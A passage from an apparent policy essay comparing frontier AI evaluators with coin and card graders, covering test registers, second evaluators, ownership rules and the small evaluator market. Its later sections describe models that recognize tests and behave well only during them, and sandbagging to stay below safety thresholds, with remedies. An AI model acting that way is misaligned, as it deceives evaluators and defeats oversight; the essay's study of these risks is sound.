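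Developers would object that entries could reveal unreleased products. The register could keep each entry sealed until the model is released or a fixed period passes, and could leave out dangerous details. The UK AI Security Institute describes similar guidance from the Canadian government's AI safety institute, under which evaluators explain their purpose and methods but withhold material on weapons or on ways to bypass a model's safeguards.

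The larger drawback is that registration might discourage early testing. A developer that wants to find and fix a problem before release may hesitate to test if every private test becomes public. Exempting private tests would create a large loophole, because a developer could call each test private until one went well. A reasonable compromise would be to register every test but publish only the number of private ones. If registration were voluntary, some developers might avoid outside evaluation altogether. METR let companies leave its pilot without public notice, and some might not have joined otherwise.

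A register can't record what happens before a developer hires an evaluator. The developer could test a model in-house against each evaluator's known methods, or ask around informally, and then sign a contract with the one most likely to approve. Requiring evaluators to register each contract or lose their accreditation would at least mean that a developer needed the evaluator's cooperation to hide one.

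California will register AI auditors but not their engagements. AB 1405, enacted in September 2026, requires auditors to register by 2029, according to Kalkar and colleagues. The same month, the state enacted a new version of SB 813, the verifier bill that had failed earlier. A state agency rather than the attorney general will approve the verifiers, and developers don't have to use them. A list of auditors helps clients check credentials, but the public still wouldn't know how many auditors a developer had tried.

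### Second evaluators, shared tests and separate owners

CAC broke into coin grading by judging coins that were already in PCGS and NGC holders. A new AI evaluator could build a reputation similarly by repeating part of an established evaluator's work with the same access. Brundage and colleagues suggest this kind of repeat evaluation as one way for an "auditor of auditors" to check quality. They envision a nonprofit modeled on the PCAOB that could withdraw accreditation, and several governments might appoint its board so that no single one controls it.

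Developers haven't generally promised this kind of access. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer's framework only 25 percent for letting outsiders replicate its evaluations. The framework offered third-party tests of safeguards if the developer thought a release warranted them, but made no explicit commitment to replication. Adding a second evaluator costs more and exposes the company's secrets to more people. It may also help less than expected if both evaluators trained in the same places. Kalkar and colleagues cite a warning that evaluators and developers share social networks and ideas about risk, which could produce a "monoculture" whose members make the same mistakes.

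Shared test methods make it easier for new evaluators to enter the market, because readers could compare their results with the leading evaluator's. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology launched a small program of this kind in July 2026. ANSI's *NIST Launches AI Technology Evaluation Program* (2026) explains that developers can volunteer their models for tests on unseen data, starting with images from quantum science, genomics and public safety. These tests are far from the ones that matter for catastrophic risk, but they show how a public body can hold the questions so that no evaluator owns them.

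Flaws in a shared test can also affect every evaluator's results at once, as FrontierMath's many faulty problems showed. Developers have more reason to train for a test that every evaluator uses. Evaluators could share the method and scoring rules but keep their own questions, though small differences in difficulty would make their scores harder to compare.

Ownership rules would prevent the situation in card grading, where one company owns three graders and also trades cards. Developers could not own shares in evaluators, and evaluators would need permission to merge. Kalkar and colleagues would also bar evaluators from selling advice or repairs to companies they assess, a restriction borrowed from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which limits what else auditors can sell to their clients. The evaluator would describe the fault and the evidence needed to show it was fixed, but someone else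 would make the repair.

Such rules would bar Anthropic from keeping its stake in Goodfire and might force Accenture to choose between evaluating Anthropic and helping businesses adopt its model. Startup evaluators would lose some of their most willing investors. Large consulting firms, which could supply staff quickly, might decide that advising AI companies pays better than evaluating them.

### Where the comparison with collectibles breaks down

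PSA grades cards for a vast number of customers and could lose almost any one of them without serious harm. Frontier AI has only a few large developers and few evaluators able to assess them. Brundage and colleagues put METR at roughly 21 to 50 staff in January 2026 and Apollo Research at 15 to 20. These small numbers weaken assignment rules and revenue caps most. If only three evaluators qualify and none may assess the same developer twice in a row, the developer knows its next evaluator will be one of the other two and can befriend both. Cooling-off periods and second evaluators also depend on the same few hundred people. Kalkar and colleagues propose that evaluators also assess schools, employers and other users of AI, which would create more clients and eventually more staff. But experience assessing an AI tutor doesn't qualify anyone to judge whether a frontier model could escape its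 developer's control.

Disclosure has limited use because readers can't inspect the evidence behind an AI evaluation as they can inspect a card in its slab. A register entry might show that an assessment took place and ended well, but give the public no way to judge the reasoning. Rules about leniency also don't help an honest evaluator whose client hides something. Brundage and colleagues describe four levels of assurance, and an auditor could rule out serious deception by the company only at the highest. They consider the top two levels out of reach for now. Repeat assessments by a second evaluator with full access are therefore more important when the evidence is secret, but secrecy also makes it easier for a developer to prevent them.

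Collectors value a grading standard that stays the same for decades because the cards stay essentially the same, but AI models keep gaining abilities, so a fixed standard for them would soon be useless. Dated versions can link this year's results to last year's, though after several revisions the link to the first version may mean very little. Constant revision also lets a lenient evaluator present any loosening as an update. However, it weakens lock-in, because an established evaluator's old tests lose value with each new generation of models. This gives a rival with better ideas more openings than SGC or BGS ever had.

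A model that can tell a test from ordinary use might behave well only during the test, a problem card graders have never faced. Brundage and colleagues warn of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms to stay below a safety threshold. The closest precedent is Volkswagen, which sold diesel cars with software that detected emissions tests and reduced pollution during them.

Test recognition makes retesting old models less reliable. Suppose a 2025 model misbehaves in 12 percent of tests and a 2026 model in 4 percent of the same tests. The newer model may be safer, or it may be better at noticing that it is in a test. If it is better at noticing, the comparison overstates the safety improvement in the developer's favor, even though the dated standard has not changed. A second evaluator using similar tests would get the same result and seem to confirm it.

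Independence can't solve this problem, because a model that recognizes a test could fool an independent evaluator as easily as one with ties to the developer. The remedies are mostly technical. Evaluators can make tests resemble ordinary use, examine the model's internal workings, and compare test results with records of how the model behaves after release. Brundage and colleagues would also stop developers from watching the tests or training on the questions, and would plant markers in the questions to reveal later whether a model has trained on them. Those measures keep a model from learning the answers in advance, but it could still recognize that it is being tested.

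The last difference is that a lenient AI evaluation can hurt people who aren't customers. A collector who overpays for a weak 10 loses money and can stop trusting the grader, but a person harmed by an AI-assisted attack may never have used the model or read its evaluation. As with car exhaust, the victims can't punish a lenient certifier by taking their business elsewhere, so L may be smaller than the harm suggests. This weakens every rule that works by informing the public, including dated standards and registers, unless a regulator, an insurer or a large buyer acts on the information.

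Compensation also has limits. PSA can buy back an overgraded card, but an evaluator with revenue of $20 million can't repay $1 billion in damage. If a bad report is exposed only by an accident, the penalty comes too late for the people it was supposed to protect, so second evaluators and regulators have to look for mistakes before anything goes wrong.
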